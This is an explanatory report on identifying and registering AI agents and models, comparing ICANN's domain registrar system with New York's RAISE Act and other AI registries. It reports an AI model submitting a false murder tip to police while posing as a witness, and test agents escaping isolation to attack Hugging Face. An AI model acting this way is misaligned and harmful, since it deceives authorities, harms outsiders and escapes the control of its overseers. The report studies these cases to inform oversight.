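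The scheme is weakest for users who run a model themselves, because no company sits between them and the website to issue an accurate ID. The proposal also favours a cautious start, in which websites could limit how fast an instance without an ID may act but should still let it in.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) places these IDs in a larger system. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links them to an agent, possibly through a trusted intermediary that keeps the name confidential. Certification covers claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and certificates can be revoked. An instance usually ends before anyone could remove it from a list, so withdrawal would mostly mean revoking a certificate or refusing to issue new IDs to the same user.

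### The NANDA index

NANDA, a project of researchers from MIT and several companies, is an index for finding agents. Raskar and colleagues expect billions or even trillions of agents, some of which would change their network location every few seconds, and they think the DNS is too slow for this. They therefore keep very little in the index itself. A lookup has four steps:

1. The caller's software looks up an agent's name, such as @company:shop, and receives a signed record of at most 120 bytes called an AgentAddr.
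2. It checks the signature and follows a link in the record to a longer document, the AgentFacts, which lists the agent's abilities, certificates and current network addresses.
3. It checks who signed the AgentFacts and whether the signer has since revoked any of the claims.
4. It connects to one of the addresses, which may be valid for several hours or for as little as 30 seconds.

The operator can host the AgentFacts anywhere and update them without changing the index. Companies, consortia or certification authorities sign the claims, and each group can decide whether to recognise the others' signatures. NANDA does not have to approve every agent. A company such as Salesforce could keep its own registry, and the index would send callers there. The identifier therefore attaches to whatever the company has chosen to call an agent.

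The signer withdraws a claim by marking it as revoked on a public status list or letting it expire. Raskar and colleagues aim for revocation in less than a second, with credentials that last under five minutes. Callers would get that speed only if they checked the status list every time. A caller that checked only the expiry date could accept a revoked credential for several minutes. Two agents that have already connected don't need the index again until their session expires, so revocation would not necessarily interrupt them.

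*TessIndex* (2026) describes an index separate from NANDA. It links each agent to an accountable owner and records the agent both in a central database and as a token on a blockchain. The same agent could appear in both indexes under unrelated identifiers, and deleting it from one would leave its entry in the other.

### Names that use the existing DNS

Google's A2A protocol takes the simpler approach of relying on domain names. An operator publishes an "Agent Card" at a standard location on its own website, listing the agent's name, skills and network address. Other agents find the card through an ordinary DNS lookup. The proposed .agent top-level domain would add a check on the registrant's identity.

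The operator issues the card and may sign it so that callers can detect tampering. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the contents are self-declared. No third party confirms which model the agent uses or how it behaves, so a dishonest operator can publish whatever it likes. The operator can withdraw the card by deleting it. If the operator refuses, the domain's registry can suspend the name, but the operator would also lose all its other agents under that name.

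Standards work has so far focused on identifying the running process. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, builds on SPIFFE, a system for identifying software inside companies. Each process gets an identifier of the form spiffe://trust-domain/path. Before issuing a certificate, the company's identity server checks details such as the machine account and the digest of the software package. The program at the other end of the connection verifies the certificate, which expires quickly unless the server renews it. This gives a company firm control over its own agents, and the payments company Block uses it in production.

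Outsiders gain less from it, because a certificate shows that they are connected to a known process but not whether an attacker has just changed that process's instructions. In April 2026 the draft's security section still read "TODO Security", and the US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper on agent identity but no implementation guidance.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases but did not mention forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police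 a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

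The police may have had one identifier from the start, because web servers normally log each visitor's IP address. The regional registry's public directory shows who holds that address. Nobody had a reason to check it, but a lookup could have led the police to Anthropic, or only to a cloud provider with thousands of customers.

The developer's name would have been the most useful addition, because it would have given the police somebody to call. The model's name would not have shown whether Anthropic or one of its many customers was using it. The police could not have checked a hash of the weights, since Anthropic does not publish them. Fingerprinting the text would also have been little help. The tip was only about 30 words long, while about 95% of the answers in the tests by Modarres and colleagues had more than 50, and their classifier could not have labelled the tip as coming from a human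 witness.

With an instance ID, the police could have quoted a code that Anthropic could match to a particular test run, and Anthropic could then have searched that run for other forms. The program that operates the browser would have to supply the ID, because the model was writing as if it were a witness and nobody could rely on it to identify itself. Anthropic would also have needed to use IDs in an internal test, which a registry of public services would probably not cover.

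NANDA and Agent Cards are designed for callers who want to find an agent, but in this case the agent contacted the police. To use either, the police website would have had to require credentials from its visitors. A site for murder tips has good reason not to, since witnesses may be afraid to give their names. If the site had followed Chan and colleagues' advice to admit visitors without an ID, the tip would have arrived just as it did.

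Even with an ID attached, the tip would have gone unread because no officer was looking through the spam. But the website's software could have checked for an ID and automatically sent a report to the company that issued it. Anthropic might then have learned about the tip that same night.

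## Accreditation and the duties that come with it

An automatic report about the false tip would have helped only if somebody at Anthropic had read and acted on it. In return for accreditation, companies that sell domain names have to read reports of abuse and, since 2024, act on them.

Registration means being listed, certification means passing a test, and accreditation means having permission to register or test others. A car is registered when it gets a number plate and certified when it passes an inspection, and the garage that inspects it must be accredited. Under ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2013), ICANN accredits registrars by setting minimum standards for handling registrations, recognising the companies that meet them and signing a contract with each one. The standards apply to the registrars, not to their customers' websites.

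### What a registrar agrees to

A company that wants to sell .org names as a registrar applies to ICANN for accreditation. ICANN can later end the accreditation agreement if the application contained a serious falsehood, or if the company knowingly keeps an officer with a felony conviction. One member of staff takes a free online course on the rules. The agreement also requires $500,000 of liability insurance, but ICANN's board waived this in 2015. The accreditation renews every five years unless the registrar is in breach or has had three notices of serious breaches in the previous two years.

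The registrar pays ICANN up to $4,000 a year, plus a fee for each name. Registrars that together pay two-thirds of all registrar fees have to approve the fee per name, so the largest registrars have a lot of influence over the income of the body that supervises them.

The registrar also deposits copies of its customer records with ICANN or an escrow agent, a third party that may use them only to check that they are complete and correctly formatted. If the agreement ends, ICANN gets the copies so that the customers' domain names can keep working under another registrar.

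Customers must give accurate contact details and update them within seven days of any change. The registrar has 15 days to check the details, which mostly means confirming that an email address or phone number works. A phishing site, which imitates a trusted organisation such as a bank to steal passwords, can do its damage well before that period ends. Governments want to re-examine the 15-day period, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a 2026 briefing for the GAC, the committee through which they advise ICANN.

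The registrar publishes a contact address for abuse reports and keeps a separate line open day and night for the police and other authorities. Someone with the power to act must review well-founded reports from the authorities within 24 hours.

ICANN can audit a registrar twice a year and visit its offices with ten days' notice. A registrar that receives a breach notice has 21 days to fix the problem. After that, ICANN can stop it from taking on new names for up to a year or terminate the agreement, and the registrar can contest either step in arbitration. A registrar in breach normally owes ICANN only its unpaid fees and the reasonable costs of enforcement, or up to five times those costs for repeated wilful breaches. These sums are small for a large registrar, and ending its accreditation would disrupt millions of innocent customers, so ICANN would find it hard to use its strongest sanction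 against the biggest companies.

### From ICANN to the registrant

A charity that buys a .org name has no contract with ICANN, but ICANN's rules still bind it because the registrar must include twelve provisions in every customer's agreement. The charity promises to keep its details accurate and states that, as far as it knows, its use of the name infringes nobody's rights. It also accepts that the registrar may suspend or cancel the name under ICANN's policies.

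These duties weaken as they pass from ICANN down to the customer. The registrar only has to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to enforce them. Many customers buy through a reseller, such as a web-hosting company, which needs no accreditation. The registrar remains responsible to ICANN for its resellers, but a complaint may have to go from ICANN to the registrar, then to the reseller and then to the customer.

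A proxy service registers a domain name itself and lets a customer use it, so the records list the service instead of the customer. The service is liable for harm from wrongful use unless it identifies the customer within seven days of receiving reasonable evidence. The 2013 agreement anticipated a separate accreditation programme for proxy services, but Hedlund's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) shows that in April 2026 ICANN was still planning how to introduce one.

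Registries and registrars also set limits before negotiating the 2024 amendments on abuse. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, the two sides agreed that the amendments would not cover website content or access to registration data, and would not make registries or registrars pass new duties on to others.

### Who can see a registrant's details

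Registrars used to publish each registrant's name and postal address in a free public directory, and the details were often wrong. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, tested a sample of records for ICANN in 2009 and 2010 and found that only 23% were fully accurate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and ICANN then let registrars remove personal details from the directory.

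Nearly 90% of generic names now have no identifying contact information there, according to an Interisle Consulting Group report summarised in CircleID's *New Data on Domain Name Contact Availability and Privacy*. The law is only part of the reason, since Interisle also found rapid growth in registrars' proxy services.

A personal blogger has good reason not to publish a home address. But a bank that finds a fake copy of its website can't tell from the directory who registered it, or whether the same person holds a hundred similar names, so it has to ask the registrar. Outside researchers also can no longer easily test whether the hidden details are accurate.

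An AI registry would have less trouble publishing developers' names, because the EU regulation protects people, not companies. But it would have the same problem as ICANN if it listed individuals who run their own agents.

### Why abusers prefer some registrars

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study for ICANN, examined what attracts criminals to particular registrars. It compared more than 29,000 domain names, half used for phishing and half legitimate, on 73 features of the registration process (CADE, *ICANN's new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration*). The phishing names cost $4.71 on average and the legitimate ones $8.62.

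Malicious domain names were linked much more strongly to discounts than to ordinary prices. Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* reports that a price one dollar lower was associated with 6.6% more malicious names, and a one-dollar discount with 49% more. Free extras such as web hosting were associated with 88% more phishing names. The largest effect was for API access, which lets customers' software register names or open accounts automatically. Registrars that offered it had 401% more malicious names, about five times as many. These are correlations, and registrars with API access may differ in other ways, so removing it might reduce abuse by less than the figure suggests.

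Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, measured how much of the market consists of abuse. About 85 million generic names were new in 2025, and by May 2026 security companies had put 8.5 million of them (10%) on blocklists, which email providers and browsers use to block dangerous sites. Rose and Aaron think the true figure may be close to 20%. They expect the listed total to reach 10.1 million by the end of 2026, because some criminals leave names unused for months. They then add two unlisted names for every three listed ones, a ratio that ICANN's researchers found among names registered in batches:

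10.1 million × 5/3 ≈ 16.8 million

The 10% figure is a count, while the 20% figure depends on whether that ratio holds for all blocklisted names. The work's sponsors included Meta and the blocklist company Spamhaus, though Interisle says they had no influence on the findings.

Abuse varies enormously between registrars. Rose and Aaron's figures for some of the main companies, with commonly owned registrars grouped together, are:

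| Registrar group | New names in 2025 | Share on blocklists |
|---|---|---|
| NiceNIC | 0.2 million | 87.6% |
| Gname | 3.1 million | 33.0% |
| Dynadot | 4.9 million | 20.9% |
| NameCheap | 14.1 million | 8.2% |
| GoDaddy | 12.9 million | 4.6% |
| Tucows | 2.7 million | 3.0% |

All of these companies have the same accreditation, so it reveals very little about how well a registrar keeps criminals out.

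A registrar can deal with individual names but miss the customer who registered them, as happened with the .loan ending. FUNNULL, a criminal hosting operation that the United States sanctioned in May 2025, registered long runs of numbered .loan names. Rose and Aaron began with 76,892 blocklisted .loan names and found almost 32,000 more that matched them in registrar, timing, hosting and pattern. All of the additional names were still active in September 2025. FUNNULL had also registered thousands more after the sanctions, some through American registrars.

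A proposal at ICANN would make registrars look for such connections. A registrar that receives an abuse report about one name would have to investigate the same customer's other names (webhosting.today, *ICANN meets June 8*, 2026). The working group aims to publish its first report by February 2027. ICANN's policy council has postponed separate work on API access for new customers, even though API access had the strongest link to abuse in the study by Nosyk and colleagues.

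### Enforcement since April 2024

Before the 2024 amendments, a registrar had to investigate reports of abuse and "respond appropriately", which could mean doing very little. Under the new clause, which Domain Incite quotes, a registrar with "actionable evidence" of abuse must promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it, taking account of the harm and possible collateral damage. Abuse here means malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. In the vote on the amendments, approval was 94% among registrars and 80% among registries.

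ICANN says it opened 192 investigations in the first six months, and that registrars and registries suspended more than 2,700 names as a result. *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) gives a two-year total of nearly 530 investigations, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 names. The post is by NiceNIC, the registrar with the highest share of blocklisted names in the table above.

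The 25,000 names equal about 0.3% of the names from 2025 alone that ended up on blocklists. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ICANN, since registrars also act on reports that it never sees and some blocklisted names fall outside its definition of abuse. DNSRF's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) found some improvement after the amendments, but gaps remained.

Formal sanctions for abuse are rare. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) counts four breach notices under the new requirements between April 2024 and early December 2025. In April 2026 ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars, mainly over unpaid fees, which are easier to prove than a failure to act "promptly" on "actionable evidence" because that takes an investigation. ICANN does sometimes act against an obvious case. In January 2026 it sent a breach notice to MainReg, a fast-growing Bulgarian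 registrar. *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that more than half of MainReg's names appeared to be abusive.

Most complaints don't help ICANN find such registrars. It dismissed as invalid 97% of the abuse complaints it closed in the year to June 2026 (ICANN, 2026). New abuse complaints reached a record 4,420 in April, against a monthly average of 1,030 over the previous year. ICANN now plans to choose registrars for review by their abuse figures instead of waiting for complaints. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), ICANN would judge the programme partly by whether abusive names go offline sooner after somebody reports them. An AI registry would probably need a similar programme from the start, because the public would know even less about which model or company had caused a problem.

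### The registrars' side

Christian Dawson, who heads i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, thinks critics expect too much of registrars. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse*, he points out that a registrar can't remove a single web page. It can only suspend the whole name, which disables every mailbox and service that uses it. An email provider can block a name on moderate suspicion and quickly undo a mistake, but a wrongful suspension may do lasting damage. Some companies give thousands of users an address under one registered name, and suspending it would cut off all of them because of one user's scam.

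Interisle replied in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that it had focused on names criminals apparently registered themselves, so suspending them would hurt only the criminals. Rose and Aaron put about 98% of the blocklisted names from 2025 in this group. Dawson's point is strong for hacked websites and shared names, but it does little to explain why tens of thousands of numbered .loan names stayed online.

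Cost is a more serious difficulty. Some names sell for as little as 49 cents in their first year, so one careful review by an employee can cost more than the sale brings in. Checks on connected names could also catch innocent customers, such as a web designer who holds names for hundreds of clients in one account. The ICANN working group has not yet assessed the effect on registrants. The Stimson Center also notes fears that a larger enforcement role would make ICANN more political and open the way to censorship.

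### A fee for every name

A registrar earns money from each name it sells, including names it ought to refuse. Suppose it sells 1,000 names at a profit of 50 cents each, 100 of them to criminals, and a check that would catch those buyers costs 20 cents per name. Checking all 1,000 names costs $200, and refusing the criminals loses another $50 in profit. The check pays for itself only if each abusive name would otherwise cost the registrar more than $2.50 in penalties, complaints and lost reputation. This calculation leaves out victims' losses, which averaged more than $150,000 per person among Americans who reported losing money to scam sites linked to FUNNULL.

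Rose and Aaron suspect that some registrars and registries profit from criminal customers, who never renew but keep coming back for new names. Their evidence is indirect. They reason that registrars would have changed their prices if these sales lost money, and that registrars would cancel many more new names for refunds if the criminals were paying with stolen cards. But low prices and growth don't always lead to abuse. The .xyz ending almost doubled to 8.7 million names in 2025, and only 3.8% of its new names ended up on blocklists.

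ICANN also earns a fee on each name. At current rates, it would earn at most $3.9 million from the 8.5 million blocklisted names, a little over 2% of its budget. That is probably too little to affect its decisions, but an AI registry could avoid any such influence by charging each company a flat fee.

### Who would be the registrar for AI

Registrars exist partly because ICANN's 450 staff could not check the details of some 250 million generic names themselves, and partly because ICANN wanted to encourage competition on price and service. Neither reason applies to frontier models, which come from a few dozen developers at most. A regulator can deal with each developer directly, as regional internet registries do with network operators and as New York does by having large developers file with a state office. Having no registrars is probably the best choice for frontier models, because developers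 couldn't shop around for a lenient one. The regulator would need enough technical staff to check the filings itself.

Deployments are much more numerous, so a registry of deployments would need help. Cloud hosts are the closest match to registrars because they know who pays them and can cut a customer off. They could help register the many smaller companies that rent computing power. With the largest developers, though, they would have a worse conflict of interest than registrars. A registrar that refuses a phisher loses a dollar or two, while a cloud host that refuses a frontier developer could lose billions, and some hosts also own shares in the developers they serve.

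Independent evaluators could test a model and certify the result before the registry lists it, but they usually can't see how customers use the model afterwards and have no way to stop them. If developers chose and paid their own evaluators, the evaluators would also be under pressure to be lenient. The registry could avoid this by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

App stores couldn't act as registrars for businesses that connect to a model directly, but the company that hosts the model could, because it already has contracts with them. It could verify each business and require it to pass the rules on to its own users. As with a registrar's chain of resellers, the host might not know who the final users are, but it could at least close the account of a business that ignored its duties. The developer of an open-weight model can write similar duties into the licence,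 but can't enforce them by closing an account.

Evidence from domain names suggests that whoever checks customers should do so before service begins, especially for customers who want to open many accounts automatically. The registry could also publish each intermediary's abuse rate. A security review recommended that ICANN identify the registrars and registries that contribute most to abuse, but ICANN's board rejected the recommendation in 2023. Customers and regulators therefore depend on outside researchers to learn how abuse rates differ between registrars such as Tucows and NiceNIC.

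## AI registries in law and in proposals

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the largest AI developers to register directly with the state, rather than through a registrar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026). China and the European Union also keep records of AI systems. Some of these schemes are lists and others work as licences, but software does not have to consult any of them before connecting to a model.

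### New York's list of developers

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the duty to register depends on training computation and revenue. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

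Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the statement must contain. The company gives its identity and every name it trades under, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts for officials. A private company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, which few shareholders reach. US securities law already makes most 5% holders of listed companies identify themselves, so the higher threshold loses less information than it otherwise would.

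The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed but omits their contacts.

The Act doesn't require the statement to name any models, although the state can ask for more information. A bank could therefore check that a developer had filed but might learn nothing about the model it was buying. For that, it would have to go to the developer's website, where the Act requires a report on each new frontier model, including its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

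Some of the most useful information stays confidential. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, describes a July incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New York requires large developers to send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the public will get only anonymised totals, in annual reports from 2028.

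A new company with no revenue could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model without having to register. It would still have to report incidents, but the Act's civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

The registry belongs to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

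### The price of not registering

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. Over a year this comes to

$1,000 × 365 = $365,000

For a developer with revenue of exactly $500 million, the fine is

$365,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.073%

of revenue. It would be a still smaller share for a bigger company, because the daily rate is the same for everyone.

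DIGIT can also demand an amount equal to the assessments the developer owes, which are its share of the cost of running the scheme. The state divides this cost among all large developers. In a hypothetical case where the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would owe $500,000, more than a year of daily fines. But a developer that registered would have to pay its share too, so filing may save it only the daily fine.

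The attorney general can seek larger penalties in court, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply to failing to publish or send a required document, making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. If a judge counted the disclosure statement as a required document, the first year without it could cost a company $1.365 million, or about 0.27% of revenue at the threshold.

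Such small fines may still be enough. Regulators already know about OpenAI and Google, so they would almost certainly notice a missing form, and filling it in takes little work. The fines would do much less to persuade a developer that badly wanted to hide a past owner or that disputed the state's right to regulate it.

Section 1428 bans operating without a current statement, as a licensing law would, but it gives DIGIT no safety standard for rejecting a statement that is complete and truthful. It also doesn't mention any power to shut a model down, so in practice it creates a list enforced by a fine. A second version of the Act could change this. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for audits by state-licensed auditors, more power to examine how companies develop models, and possible limits on their computing resources.

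### Registries elsewhere

Most of the other schemes list something different from New York's.

| Scheme | What it records | What it keeps from the public | What it can refuse | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Large developers and their owners | Contacts, incident reports and internal-risk summaries | Only incomplete or false filings | List |
| China, generative AI | Services offered to the public | Test results and safety assessments | A service's launch | Licence in practice |
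| EU, largest models | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the European Commission selects | Most technical details | Nothing before release, though the Commission can later order a withdrawal | List with a power of recall |
| EU, high-risk systems | Systems for uses such as hiring and education | Entries for policing, migration and border control | Nothing on safety grounds | List |
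| California | Incident reports, but no register of developers | The reports themselves | Nothing | Reporting duty |
| US federal review | Models that developers volunteer | The review framework, as of October 2026 | Nothing formally | Voluntary review |

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) traces China's national registry to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its name, the algorithm's area of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issues a filing number, which the company must display on its website or app.

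A generative AI service for the public also needs a second, more demanding filing before it launches. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The questions mostly test for banned content, including political content. Officials call the procedure a filing, but it works like a licence, because a service that fails can't lawfully open to the public. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

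The regulator had accepted 302 generative services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total roughly doubled by November 2025. A company that builds an app on someone else's accepted model goes through a lighter registration, and the app must show the model's name and filing number. Users can therefore trace the app to the model's entry, which New York's list would not allow.

App stores also help with enforcement. Shortly before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed a permit. Removal immediately cuts off most of an app's new users, even if officials never fine the company.

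**The European Union.** The EU has separate arrangements for models and for the systems built with them. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed 10²⁵ training operations, or that it will, so the notice can arrive before training has finished. The developer may argue that the model is less risky than its training compute suggests, and the Commission may disagree. The Commission must also publish a list of these models.

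The duty to notify began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover at New York's $500 million threshold, 3% is $15 million, about 41 times what New York's daily fines would total over a year. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this would not affect downloaded copies of open weights.

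The EU AI Act's public database is for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, since other parts of the Act set the safety requirements. Registration was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the latest.

California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds as New York but creates no register of developers. Large developers publish their safety frameworks, and incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents the law as a way to collect evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies verify the companies'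 claims.

SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required cloud companies to check who their customers were and developers to build a means of shutdown into their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These requirements would have given the state much of what a registry needs for enforcement, although the bill would not have created a registry.

Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, all three of which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

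President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department published draft rules for quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new president can end a registry that depends on an executive order by revoking the order, which is a good reason to create the registry by statute.

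According to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Trump's June 2026 order set up voluntary national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licences before deployment. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

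The government can also use export controls to require a licence. Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department did this for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. For a company with customers abroad, this gives Washington much more power to refuse permission than New York has, even though the federal review is voluntary and New York's registration is mandatory.

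### A registry that customers must check

*AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote in 2024, is the most detailed proposal for a model registry. It grew out of a 2023 essay by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly. The paper proposes that each government run a national registry of frontier models and require developers to register a model before giving the public access to it.

A model would qualify if it met any one of four tests:

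- at least 10²⁶ training operations
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- at least 10¹² parameters active while it runs
- at least 10²³ training operations, for a model trained mainly on data from a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make such work easier

These tests overlap a good deal. By the usual rule of thumb for training computation, a model trained on 10¹⁴ tokens reaches 10²⁶ operations once it has about 170 billion parameters, so the data test matters mainly for smaller models trained on very large amounts of text. The fourth test is the most important addition, because a specialised biology model could be dangerous with a thousandth of a frontier model's computation.

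The developer would report the model's size, computation, hardware, training data and general architecture. It would also report whether the weights were open, how it protected the model, and how it would monitor the model after release. It would have to share the results of any tests it had run, but it would not have to run particular tests. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now because they think safety testing is too immature for officials to know what standard to set. They want the registry to gather the information officials would need to set one later.

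Most of each entry would be confidential. The public could search for a model and learn only whether its developer had registered it. McKernon and colleagues worry that publishing more could reveal trade secrets, help criminals learn what a model can do, or help saboteurs find the data centres. They also admit that a private registry would meet less resistance from the companies.

The proposal relies mostly on customers for enforcement. Each model would get a unique identifier and a digital certificate. Anyone using a qualifying model would have to verify that it was registered, and those who didn't could face fines. American employers and pharmacies have similar duties: employers must check that new staff may legally work, and pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. McKernon and colleagues expect the duty to work best for businesses that build a model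 into their products, such as phone makers and search engines, and see little point in prosecuting individual users. Customers would have perhaps 6 to 12 months to learn the rules.

Developers that failed to register would also pay a percentage of turnover or a daily fine. The proposal does not set the percentage, but one of its examples is Meta's €1.2 billion privacy fine in 2023, about 2% of annual turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a 2% fine would be about $10 million, 27 times New York's yearly total.

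The duty to check would legally require customers to use the registry somewhat like a lookup service. But a customer who doesn't find a model there can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model is too small to qualify, because the customer can't see how much computation went into it. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers could guarantee to their large clients that a model is either registered or exempt. It would be simpler for the registry to list confirmed exemptions too, so that customers could look up either status.

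The digital certificate could also mislead people. McKernon and colleagues compare it to a website's padlock icon and at one point call it a "stamp of approval", although nobody at the registry would have approved the model. People would be less likely to take a plain number as a sign of a safety test that never took place.

A registry like this would also give officials more power than "no licensing" implies. Hadfield and colleagues would punish deceptive disclosures with at least de-registration. Because they would also ban unregistered models, an official could take a model off the lawful market by deleting its entry. That may be the right response to a developer that lies about dangerous capabilities, but the developer would want the same notice, hearing and right of appeal as a licence holder.

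### Can officials run it?

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues assessed registration, along with disclosure, licensing and auditing, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argue that many proposals for regulating AI are technically or institutionally infeasible, don't fit the harm they are meant to prevent, or pursue conflicting goals. Cuéllar was a co-author, so he helped to write both a call for registration and one of the main warnings about it.

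One technical difficulty is deciding when a changed model needs a new entry. McKernon and colleagues have a fairly good answer for ordinary updates. Developers could group similar models into families, report a minor version by name only, and submit a full entry when a version exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, computation or data by 20%. They would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. All members of a family would have to meet the rules for its most dangerous member, which would discourage developers from putting all their models into one family.

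However, a small amount of fine-tuning, far below the 20% threshold, can remove a model's safety training. The proposal would also require a new entry when a dangerous capability rises by 20%, but by its own account, reliable tests for this did not yet exist. The registry would therefore be much better for tracking a model's growth than for tracking increases in how dangerous it is.

It would also depend heavily on what developers chose to report. Officials could compare a claimed amount of computation with cloud bills or electricity use, but they would need staff with the time and skill to do so. McKernon and colleagues want the government to do these checks itself. They cite recent Boeing crashes, for which investigators blamed shortcomings in a system that let the company certify parts of its own aircraft. New York's first full-time hire is a lawyer with experience in technology compliance,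 a sensible choice for checking disclosure statements, but checking a training run would also take engineers.

Secrecy makes false entries in a registry harder to catch. Outside researchers discovered how much abuse rates differ between domain registrars because domain names are public. If the details of a model's entry are confidential, outsiders can't check them, and the public has to trust a small office to notice a false figure. The registry could publish the less sensitive details, such as the release date, the developer and which evaluators had tested the model, and still keep the weights, methods and security arrangements secret.

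The 2024 proposal would not cover internal models, because a developer has no duty to register a model until it offers it to the public. The registry would therefore have had no entry for the research model involved in the July attack. McKernon and colleagues accept that models can do harm before release, but they think that registering them earlier would require much more government infrastructure and cooperation from companies. New York's quarterly summaries and the EU's early notification have since shown that a lighter duty is possible.

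Despite these objections, a registry that recorded only who was responsible for each large model and how to reach them at night would save time in an emergency. The objections apply mainly to the expectation that an easily completed form can prove a model is safe.

### How many entries there would be

A registry's workload depends on what counts as an entry. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed the 10²⁶ threshold used in New York and California. Both are 90% ranges.

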